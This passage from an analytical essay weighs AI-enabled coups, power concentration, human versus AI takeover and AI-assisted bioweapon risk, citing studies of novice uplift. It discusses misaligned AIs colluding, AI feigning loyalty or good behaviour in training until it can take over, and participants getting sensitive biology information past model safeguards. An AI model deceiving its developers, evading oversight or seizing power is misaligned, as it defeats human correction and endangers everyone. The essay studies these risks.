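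This is the least convincing of the routes. Davidson himself knows of no private group that has seized a country using a new technology it developed. The 10,000-drone figure is a guess. A government with a large intelligence service would also have strong reasons to watch a company that could equip an army. The route looks more plausible if the president is the company's ally and chooses not to interfere.

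An elected leader can instead take power by dismantling the checks on him. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which he describes as a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. AI could help such a leader win elections, find legal loopholes and replace officials who might refuse his orders. Governments often lack the staff to enforce every law fully, but cheap AI labour could also let him investigate all his opponents for minor offences while ignoring those of his friends.

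But Davidson finds it hard to see how a leader could gain absolute power quickly in the United States by this route alone. Amending the constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states, and senators serve for six years. He also doubts that AI will be able to convince just anyone of just anything, because people rely on sources they have come to trust over many years. He thinks the leader might instead create a legally doubtful new legislature, as happened in Venezuela, or use his growing authority to automate the army carelessly and then stage a military coup.

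Any of these routes would give the plotter control of only one country. Davidson thinks that someone who wanted to control the whole world might do best to start with the United States, because it leads in AI and is already very powerful. He cites a comparison by Shulman, in which the British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, after the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already about 25%, and it would rise to about 73% if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Even then, the country's ruler would not automatically control other countries, particularly those with nuclear weapons, so a human takeover of the world is considerably more speculative than a coup.

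### How the two dangers differ

No country is likely to let an AI become president, so AI systems would find it much harder than a person would to dismantle a democracy from within. They could help a human leader do it, but would still have to take power from that leader later. People can also set up companies, sign contracts for military equipment and push through a careless automation programme despite criticism, all of which AI systems would struggle to do without human allies.

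AI takeover is easier in one respect, because misaligned AIs from different companies are more likely to work together than secretly loyal ones. Wiblin objected on 80,000 Hours that a secretly loyal AI could still make a deal with another company's misaligned AI and share the gains. Davidson agreed. But if alignment is easy, the other company's AI is probably aligned and will refuse. Having at least two independent developers therefore protects much better against human power grabs than against AI takeover, since one company's AI can audit the other's. This protection disappears if a government merges the companies or one gets far ahead.

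Neither human power grabs nor AI takeover is clearly the greater risk. Human plotters have more legal ways to gain power than misaligned AIs do, but they probably have fewer AI systems on their side. If alignment turns out to be easy, both risks are fairly low as long as several companies stay close in AI capabilities, but power grabs become the more serious worry if one project dominates.

### Power without a coup

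Hadshar agrees with Davidson that power grabs are a serious danger, but she puts more weight than he does on other ways power could become concentrated. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects messier changes, more continuous with today's politics, to matter a lot. She worries most about combinations, where a company grows rich, influences what people believe, and perhaps takes over an institution.

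Like the argument about gradual disempowerment, the economic part of her case begins with people losing the bargaining power their labour gives them. Rich people would also find it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants more staff today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take the job, and get them to work well together. With AI, he could pay for more copies of a system instead.

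Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some states funded by oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people, whose taxes they don't need. Norway is a counterexample, a healthy democracy with a lot of oil. One explanation is that it already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for other established democracies. But by Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If AI eventually provided nearly all of a government's revenue, Norway's experience would be much less reassuring.

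Three countries or regions are too few to show which explanation is right. The Gulf states had no strong democracies for oil to weaken, so they don't show what happens when an established democracy stops depending on its taxpayers. No country has yet used AI to end that dependence.

Qureshi doubted that voters would give up rights that earlier generations fought hard to win, especially since democracies already let retired and unemployed people vote. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. She imagines AI systems from large technology companies helping parties choose candidates, who compete to offer better benefits to people who no longer have jobs. Voters might be rich and fairly content, while a small group decided foreign policy, investment and much of what people read. She thinks governments will probably redistribute some of the wealth, but people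 who live on benefits the state can withdraw have less power than people who can strike.

In more extreme versions, one company or country grows so much faster than the rest that it ends up with over 99% of the world's resources, or claims the resources of outer space before anyone else. 80,000 Hours calls these routes quite speculative. Today no country produces more than about a quarter of world output, and no company produces as much as 1%.

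In the informational part of the case, Hadshar explains why people might not prevent power from becoming extremely concentrated, even though nearly everyone would lose if it did. Change may be too fast to follow, companies and governments may keep their work secret, or people may depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them.

In the profile's fictional example, the president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies. Economic models built with one company's AI predict disaster if he does. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers get persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest, and the proposal quietly fails. 80,000 Hours says this kind of influence is the least studied part of the argument and probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself.

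The wider case includes several routes to concentrated power that need no soldiers or conspiracy, which implies that such concentration is more likely. But these routes are also less clearly misuse. An executive who builds a secret loyalty into an AI system is clearly misusing AI, while a company that grows rich by selling a better product may not be. Some of what Hadshar describes is closer to gradual disempowerment, so counting the whole danger as misuse overstates how much of it comes from people deliberately doing harm.

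### Reasons for doubt

Davidson thinks a power grab in the United States probably won't happen. When Wiblin asked him on 80,000 Hours for a percentage, he said any number would be made up, though he wouldn't be confident that the chance was below 1%. Wiblin's own estimate was a fair bit higher. Davidson and his colleagues consider the danger plausible and comparable in importance to AI takeover, but no detailed estimate supports that judgement. The comparison also depends on how bad rule by a person would be, which their report mostly leaves aside.

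80,000 Hours considers the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but accepts that power may stay distributed. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to give one group an overwhelming lead, or several companies may stay close together and sell similar systems to everyone. Governments may tax the profits and pass laws against the worst abuses. Someone plotting a coup may also decide not to risk it if they fear their AI is misaligned.

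A related objection is that rivals will resist while power is still widely distributed, which Davidson finds the most convincing reason for optimism. Rivals will also have their own AI advisers, but these may be less capable than the plotter's, and politicians may not listen to them.

Rivals can stop a plotter only if they recognise the danger in time, and he can explain most of his early steps innocently. He might say that he is keeping a model secret for safety, or that the army needs it urgently because of a foreign threat, and he may even believe it. Davidson thinks the most likely culprit is someone who keeps seeking a little more influence and only considers seizing power once it has become easy.

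Whistleblowers may not stop a coup plotter either. Volkswagen built software that made its cars pollute less during official tests than on the road, and many employees must have gone along with it. People would presumably be much more willing to report a coup than a rigged emissions test, but a plotter who uses AI instead of colleagues might have nobody to report him.

Davidson doesn't expect other countries to help much. They rarely manage to reverse a coup even in a weak state, and they would be much more cautious if the new ruler had nuclear weapons.

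Some people worry that work to prevent power grabs could backfire. It could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them that their rivals are about to seize power and that they should act first. A measure could also move the danger from one person to another. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies would make a coup by a chief executive harder, but it could give officials the control they need for a coup of their own. Because of these risks, 80,000 Hours prefers work that a plotter can't easily use, such as auditing models, to detailed descriptions of how to seize power. The risks are good reasons to choose projects carefully, but they don't reduce the danger of a power grab.

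The most radical alternative is to ban superintelligence until people know how to use it well. One reader of Hadshar's profile considered this the best option and complained that the profile didn't suggest it. A ban that held would prevent the first step in the table, so it would protect against both AI takeover and the most extreme power grabs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had suggested that the risk of coups might persuade governments to slow AI down if the evidence for misalignment didn't.

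But a ban would have to bind the governments that enforce it. If one of them secretly continued its project while everyone else obeyed, a few officials would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. A ban would also fail to prevent some dangerous uses of weaker AI. Even without superintelligence, a president could use AI to watch his opponents, enforce the law selectively against them, or replace officials who might object.

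## Whether rule by a person would be better than rule by a misaligned AI

How much attention human takeover deserves depends partly on how bad rule by a person would be. The traditional view is that it would be much better than rule by an AI with alien values, because even a selfish dictator might leave most of the universe's resources for something good.

Davidson (2025) made the opposite case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note published in January and revised in May. He leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He also posted the note on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, where it drew dozens of replies. One commenter called the subject a blind spot and found it embarrassing how little the community had thought about whether a future under human control would be good. Another disagreed, recalling that several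 people had considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

### What a dictator would leave for everyone else

If civilisation spreads to other galaxies, most of what matters will happen far from the ruler. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks this favours a human ruler over a misaligned AI, because power-seekers can have terrible plans for the people around them but rarely have strong preferences about places they will never see. The commenter therefore expects the dictator's immediate surroundings to be bad, the regions he can easily communicate with to be somewhat better, and most of the universe to be pretty good.

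A reply pointed out that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone ought to live. A ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might also send machines to distant stars to store their energy for his own use, leaving none for anyone else. Even a dictator's indifference to other galaxies would be poor protection, because although he would have no reason to spoil them, he would also have no particular reason to let other people settle them.

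The commenters also disagreed about whether humanity would survive. One argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, while an AI that has taken over has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction as a side effect. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test the claim about people, because past conquerors needed other people's help and so had practical reasons to treat some people well. This commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred.

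The first commenter answered that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, whether that is love or having everyone cower before them. The other commenter expected AI systems to make equally satisfying companions, since they could be funnier, friendlier and braver than any human. A human ruler would probably keep some people alive, so the species would survive, but he might keep only a few thousand admirers.

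Survival matters more if the survivors could later recover. A human ruler can die, change his mind or come to care about his subjects, and one commenter could imagine plausible ways for a human takeover to eventually lead to something good. Others replied that the ruler would ask his AI how to make his power permanent, and that the AI might make him immortal and protect him from assassins. A human takeover still looks easier to recover from than an AI takeover, but the difference shrinks as the ruler's AI becomes more capable.

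Davidson warned on 80,000 Hours that human rule could also be the first stage of an AI takeover, if the AI that helped the ruler was only pretending to be loyal. In that case, the human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover.

### Davidson's case for the AI

Davidson's first premise is that the AI models of the time behaved better than most people. He called them humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This rewards a model only for appearing nice and helpful. Companies can also monitor a model constantly and look for signs of what it is thinking, which society can't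 do with people.

His critics worry about the word "appearing". One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals were, because this would give it the best chance of pursuing them later. Training acts on behaviour, so it couldn't distinguish a kind AI from one waiting for that chance. If this is right, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about the values of an AI that could take over the world.

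Another commenter described Anthropic's model Claude as a fictional character that an underlying system plays, and noted that users can get the same system to play unpleasant characters. Someone asked in reply what it would mean for an AI to differ from a role it played in every relevant situation. One test suggested in the discussion was to convince a model that it controls the world and see whether it stops being nice. But an AI clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to see through the test.

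Models have also faced fewer temptations than people. In experiments where models played games of cooperation, they had no real money at stake, so they may have behaved better than they would with something to lose. A commenter who had looked at these experiments guessed that Claude was more altruistic than the typical Western person, but that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. That guess weakens the first premise, which is meant to cover AI models in general.

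His second premise is that developers can keep selecting for decency as AI becomes more capable, with each generation helping to supervise the next. Davidson explains why this could fail. Developers are running out of internet text, so future models may do most of their later training in automated environments, where a program checks whether they have finished a task. That would reward drives such as using resources efficiently, doing nothing the task doesn't require and disliking a clock that shows they are behind schedule. If an AI with mainly these drives took over, it might use the future for something almost worthless to people.

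To reduce this danger, Davidson suggests, among other things, training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it has colleagues and customers, and sometimes rating how it treats them. He thinks an AI with even some training in kindness would probably waste large parts of the future but still create a great deal of value. One commenter thought this view would hold if training kept relying mainly on text and a little human feedback. But the commenter expected developers to reward results much more heavily, as OpenAI had with o1, and thought this would make alignment much harder.

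Davidson also doubts that AI would care about anything alien, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn. A commenter objected that AI systems often learn goals different from the intended ones, such as recognising rulers instead of tumours. The example supports Davidson on one point, since rulers are familiar objects. But an AI that cared only about rulers would make no better use of the universe than one with a goal nobody could understand. Davidson needs the AI's goals to be good as well as understandable, and shared concepts don't guarantee that.

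His last main premise is that people who seize power are likely to be unusually bad. He expects such a person to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others), and they might be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to hurt people for its own satisfaction, and developers will try not to reward cruelty.

Davidson acknowledges that such people often behave badly because it gets them something. A world leader with amazing technology and no material needs would have less reason to mistreat anyone, so his behaviour might improve once his power was secure. But this wouldn't help if he enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

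Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. He fears that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes, for instance in responding to threats, that a very intelligent AI would avoid. But he accepts that a person who followed AI advice could do equally well. Someone who had just used AI to take over the world would have excellent advice, so the concern about competence matters only if the ruler stopped listening to it.

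### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

The comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. The average AI may be kinder than the average person, but neither is likely to take over the world. An AI takeover would be evidence that the AI's developers failed to align it, just as a takeover by a person would be evidence of that person's bad character.

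An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Imagine 100 possible AI systems, 90 with good values and 10 with bad ones. If they had the chance, one of the good systems and nine of the bad ones would take over. Now imagine 100 powerful people, 70 of whom would rule well and 30 badly. One of the 70 and three of the 30 would seize power.

The AI looks like the safer choice before any takeover, but it is the worse ruler after one. Overall, 90% of the AI systems have good values and 70% of the people would rule well. Among those that take over, these shares fall to 10% of the AI systems and 25% of the people.

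Davidson thinks that considering only the people or AIs who would take over should, on balance, make people more worried about AI. People know roughly how human values vary, and most humans like happiness, love, games and friendship. They know much less about the values of future AI, so they should consider a wider range, including very bad values. If only agents with bad values seized power, this wider range could make AI rulers worse than human ones even if AI had better values on average. One commenter doubted that the ranges differed so much and expected human and AI takeovers to have fairly similar distributions of outcomes, partly because the commenter had a low opinion of what ordinary people would do with such power.

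Davidson then qualifies this argument. He argues that an agent with good long-term goals might still seize power to achieve them, so the main restraint is respect for the law and for other people's freedom. For an AI, the most important trait is corrigibility, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. A takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values, since corrigibility may be difficult to achieve for reasons that don't apply to kindness.

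This qualification could reverse the result of the example. If a tenth of the good AI systems and a tenth of the bad ones would take over, that would be nine good systems and one bad one. An AI that took over would then have good values 90% of the time, compared with 10% under the earlier assumption. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two, but there is very little evidence about where.

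Several commenters thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is. If it is extremely hard, nearly all of the 100 AI systems have bad values to begin with, so a takeover provides almost no new evidence about them. When Davidson asked one of these commenters whether the difficulty of alignment affected how bad an AI takeover would be or only how likely it was, the commenter said it affected both, which seems right. People who are more pessimistic about alignment should therefore expect AI takeover to be worse as well as more likely.

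The same reasoning applies to people, because it matters who gets the opportunity to rule. One commenter worried that an AI company might refuse to use its best models for its own research because of safety concerns, but fail to stop someone from stealing them. Any ruler would then be someone able and willing to break into a large company, or perhaps the US government. If the company kept its models secure, the people in control would probably be better, though another commenter wasn't confident that even the US government would use such power well.

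How easy it is to seize power also affects what kind of person would try. If a takeover required years of plotting and murder, only someone ruthless would attempt it. But the person Davidson described to 80,000 Hours as the most likely culprit would act only once a takeover had become easy, and he might sincerely believe that he would use the power for good. Seizing power when it is this easy is weaker evidence of cruelty, though he could still become a vain ruler who never admitted a mistake.

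### "Might be worse" and worse in expectation

One commenter noticed that readers were taking *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* to claim that human takeover was worse in expectation (on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability), although Davidson wrote only "might be" in the title. After reading the arguments, the commenter believed that human takeover was better in expectation, with significant uncertainty. Davidson's conclusion is stronger than his title, but he presents it as a leaning.

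A human takeover could be better than an AI takeover in most cases and still be worse in expectation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 1 and an AI takeover is worth 0. A human ruler has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 0.5 and a 10% chance of being a vengeful sadist who causes so much suffering that the future is worth –6. People would be better off under the human nine times out of ten, but the expected value of his rule is –0.15, which is lower than the AI's 0.

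That result depends on treating some futures as worse than extinction. One commenter thought extinction could be preferable to rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering. Another thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, apart from deliberately created hells. If the worst future in the example were worth 0 instead of –6, human rule would have an expected value of 0.45 and would clearly be the better choice.

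Davidson makes a good case that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. His case that it is worse on average is much weaker, because it relies on an AI keeping most of its good values even though its developers failed to stop it taking over. The traditional view that AI takeover is worse on average seems more likely to be right, but the gap between the two outcomes is probably not very large, because a dictator who kept humanity alive could still waste most of the future or make it miserable.

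### Can neglectedness make up for lower severity?

When they announced *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his colleagues claimed that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the case for working to prevent human takeover would be strong because so few people were doing so. One way to test this claim is to estimate the value of one more worker as roughly the probability of the catastrophe times its severity, divided by the number of people already working to prevent it.

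If AI takeover has a severity of 1, a human takeover with a severity of 0.1 would destroy a tenth as much value. In a hypothetical case, AI takeover has a 10% probability and 1,000 people working on it, while human takeover has a 3% probability and 30 people. These numbers are invented, although the staffing figures are close to the real estimates.

For AI takeover, the formula gives 0.10 × 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001. For human takeover, it gives 0.03 × 0.1 ÷ 30, which is also 0.0001. The much smaller number of people working on human takeover offsets its lower probability and severity, so one more person would do as much good on either problem. If human takeover were as bad as AI takeover, with a severity of 1, its figure would be 0.001, and one more person would do ten times as much good working on it as on AI takeover.

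The formula assumes that the two problems are equally tractable, but they may not be. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on each problem would reduce the risk of AI takeover by 10% but the risk of human takeover by only 2%, perhaps because a determined president could repeal any rule that researchers proposed. Human takeover would then be a fifth as tractable, and each new person working on it would do a fifth as much good as the formula implies. If early work on human takeover were unusually easy, it could instead be the more tractable problem.

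The table shows the good one more person would do by working on human takeover, divided by the good they would do by working on AI takeover, using the same invented probabilities and staff numbers.

| Severity of human takeover | A fifth as tractable | Equally tractable | Twice as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

So if human takeover is a tenth as severe as AI takeover and equally tractable, it is about as good a problem to work on, because it is more neglected. This supports a modest version of the claim, since there is a strong case for working on a problem that equals the communities' top priority. But it doesn't justify putting human takeover first, and even the modest version fails if human takeover is much less tractable.

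The claim also depends on how likely each kind of takeover is. If each had a 10% chance, one more worker would do more than three times as much good trying to prevent human takeover as trying to prevent AI takeover, even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad. If AI takeover had a 50% chance and human takeover a 3% chance, with the same difference in severity, that worker would do only a fifth as much good working on human takeover as on AI takeover.

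However, a severity of 0.1 is quite an optimistic estimate for human rulers. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a severity of 0.1 means that the average person who seized the world would preserve nine-tenths of that value. A ruler might do this by giving most of the universe to other people and letting them live as they liked. The average usurper seems less likely to do so, since many could be cruel, fanatical or unwilling to share.

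Uncertainty about severity strengthens the case for working on human takeover, because the formula should use the average of the possible values. For example, if someone thought the severity was equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, the average would be 0.55. With equal tractability, one more worker would then do five and a half times as much good on human takeover as on AI takeover. To make human takeover a high priority, it is enough for Davidson to show that it has a substantial chance of being nearly as bad as AI takeover, even if it is less bad in expectation.

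The value of an extra worker also depends on the severity of the takeovers they could prevent. One commenter observed that alignment work makes the most difference in worlds where developers only just fail or only just succeed at aligning AI. An AI that they almost aligned is more likely to keep some human values, so the takeovers that a little more work would prevent may be milder than average. This somewhat lowers the value of one more alignment researcher, unless the same work also improves the values of AI systems that take over anyway.

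The staffing figure for human takeover is also questionable, because judges, journalists and officials help to prevent power grabs too. If their work were worth as much as another 270 specialists' work, the formula should use 300 people instead of 30. The value of one more worker on human takeover would then be a tenth of the figures in the table. If the two problems were equally tractable, human takeover would have to be as bad as AI takeover to be equally good to work on.

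The advantage of working on human takeover would also shrink as people responded to the argument and joined the field. At full severity and equal tractability, it would fall from tenfold to fivefold once 60 people worked on human takeover, and disappear at 300. A large advantage for the next recruit is therefore a reason to expand a small field several times over, but not to move most of the 1,000 people who work on misalignment.

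## The case that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks matter as much

Far more people could attempt destructive misuse than a power grab, and the case for ranking it alongside AI takeover starts from that difference.

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* and Hendrycks and colleagues argue in much the same way that AI spreads the skills needed to make dangerous weapons, and that an attack becomes more likely as more people acquire those skills. They add that defences improve too slowly to stop such an attack, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

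### From dangerous skills to a catastrophe

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, only a handful of leading scientists could synthesise a new virus a few decades ago. The price of custom-made DNA has since halved about every 15 months, so a lack of expertise is a growing part of what holds attackers back. A chatbot can supply some of that expertise. Unlike a textbook, it can suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions.

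AI could also help people who are already experts. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it proposed 40,000 within six hours. These were only designs on a computer, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. 80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons, but thinks AI might also lead to weapons nobody has imagined. It points out that physicists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

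80,000 Hours thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than large companies and major governments to have AI that can invent such weapons. But they might steal a model, get around its safeguards, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

The second step is that the risk grows with the number of people able to start a pandemic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With 100,000, it is about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument when they say the risk is proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment.

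The weak point is the assumption that newcomers are as likely to attack as people who already have the skills. They could be more likely to, because a trained virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. They could also be less likely to, if most people who want to commit mass murder choose simpler weapons and would never spend months in a laboratory, even with an AI's help.

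A virus can spread faster than people can defend against it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. But governments can act before an attack, for instance by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The United States brought in new rules on such orders in autumn 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the government is giving the lab £100 million and OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it up to £200 million.

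The step is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A company can send out a software update overnight, whereas vaccinating a population takes months. But hospitals and power stations often run old software that nobody updates.

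Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Black Death, which they say killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today. Someone could in principle design a virus worse than any natural plague.

### Would humanity recover?

People who rank problems by existential risk can accept all four steps and still put destructive misuse well below AI takeover, because humanity could rebuild after almost any attack, while an AI takeover might be permanent.

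In 2020, Toby Ord estimated the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. These estimates are a useful benchmark because they date from before chatbots could help anyone with biology. The share due to AI misuse should be smaller than one in thirty, since engineered pandemics include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. But 80,000 Hours also quotes Ord's estimate of one in thirty for unforeseen dangers from human activity, some of which could be weapons that AI helps to invent. Even on the very generous assumption that both figures consist entirely of AI misuse, the risk from misuse would be about one in fifteen, which is large but only two-thirds of Ord's figure for unaligned AI.

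Forecasters disagree about how often a catastrophic pandemic would lead to extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which biorisk experts gave median estimates of 3% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 and 1% for extinction. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.8% and 0.01%. Dividing these medians gives a crude estimate, but it suggests that the experts expected about one such catastrophe in three to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. The superforecasters' figures strongly support the objection that humanity would recover, while the experts' figures undermine it.

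The experts may know more about what biology makes possible. Natural diseases have no goal, but an attacker could plan to kill everyone, and Aum Shinrikyo showed that some people want to. This is the best reply to the objection, but it relies mainly on AI helping experts to make new weapons. A beginner who copies a known virus might kill millions but is very unlikely to kill everyone. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk should therefore pay more attention to how AI can help a skilled team than to how it can help a beginner.

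Attacks could also lead to something worse by starting a war. A cyberattack might trigger the launch of nuclear weapons or let a group steal the information it needs for a biological weapon, though 80,000 Hours doesn't think one could come close to causing extinction by itself. It puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at one in three, and thinks such a war would be more likely to cause extinction if states had new weapons of mass destruction. But AI might also prevent wars, for instance by reducing false alarms about missile launches, and 80,000 Hours is unsure whether AI will make conflict much more likely in the short term.

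Another reason for concern is that destructive misuse could come before AI is able to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that severe misuse could destabilise society and make other risks more likely. For example, a government dealing with a pandemic would have little attention left for whether the next AI system is aligned. This supports starting work on misuse early, but it doesn't show that misuse is as dangerous as takeover overall.

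Finally, many people think that millions of deaths matter a great deal whether or not humanity recovers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, though with a lot of uncertainty.

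That is a serious risk by the standards of ordinary public policy. But even counting only people alive today, AI takeover ranks far higher if Ord was right about unaligned AI and a takeover would kill all eight billion people. The expected toll would then be 800 million over a century, or eight million a year, which is more than 600 times the toll from lone attackers. The two tolls would be equal if the chance of such a takeover were about 1 in 7,000 over the century. Concern for present lives is therefore a strong argument for working on misuse if someone thinks AI takeover is extremely unlikely or would leave most people alive, and a fairly weak one otherwise.

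### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and without instruction. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

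Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, but the result was still a surprise, since the researchers had designed the trial assuming that AI would roughly double the success rate.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore looked for signs of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and people with AI usually got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4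 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

That upper limit is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because even a 2.6-fold increase is far smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. But it applies to a single task and to the average participant. An attacker would have to complete many tasks in a row, so a modest advantage on each could add up to a large one. The attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment, which the trial provided.

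The participants may not have used AI very well. Forty per cent of those with access to it never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily put into words, so written advice is of limited use.

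Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. For one important task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The others often didn't because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded.

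So the obstacle was partly bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their analysis can't show whether the people who received bad advice would have succeeded with better advice. The 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest. But the analysis is a good reason not to treat the trial as evidence about current AI, and Hong and colleagues themselves warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

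AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The AI systems often did better alone than beginners did using them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

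The contrast between the two studies suggests that the difficulty of the physical work is now the main protection against amateurs. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this difficulty, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, most people kept cells alive even without AI, though the researchers had expected beginners to find this hard. But hardly anybody completed the whole sequence, so calling the barrier a myth seems too strong.

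No comparable trial has yet tested the models of 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners planned how they would make a dangerous virus, without access to a laboratory. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

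Several groups of forecasters have tried to turn this evidence into probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% or 14%, respectively.

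Most of the participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant the risk was five times as high as they thought.

A later survey suggests that AI passing the test worried a second group much less than the first group had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial and estimate the chance of a major outbreak in 2028. Although AI had passed the virology test by then, their median estimate for an outbreak was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and defined an outbreak slightly differently.

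The second group also overestimated how well people with AI would do in the laboratory. The median prediction was that 27% would complete the core tasks, over five times the actual figure. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40%. After seeing the results, 65people answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

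These forecasts include accidental leaks as well as attacks, and 100,000 deaths is far fewer than COVID-19 caused. They therefore support the claim that AI could make a serious but recoverable disaster more likely, and provide almost no evidence about extinction.

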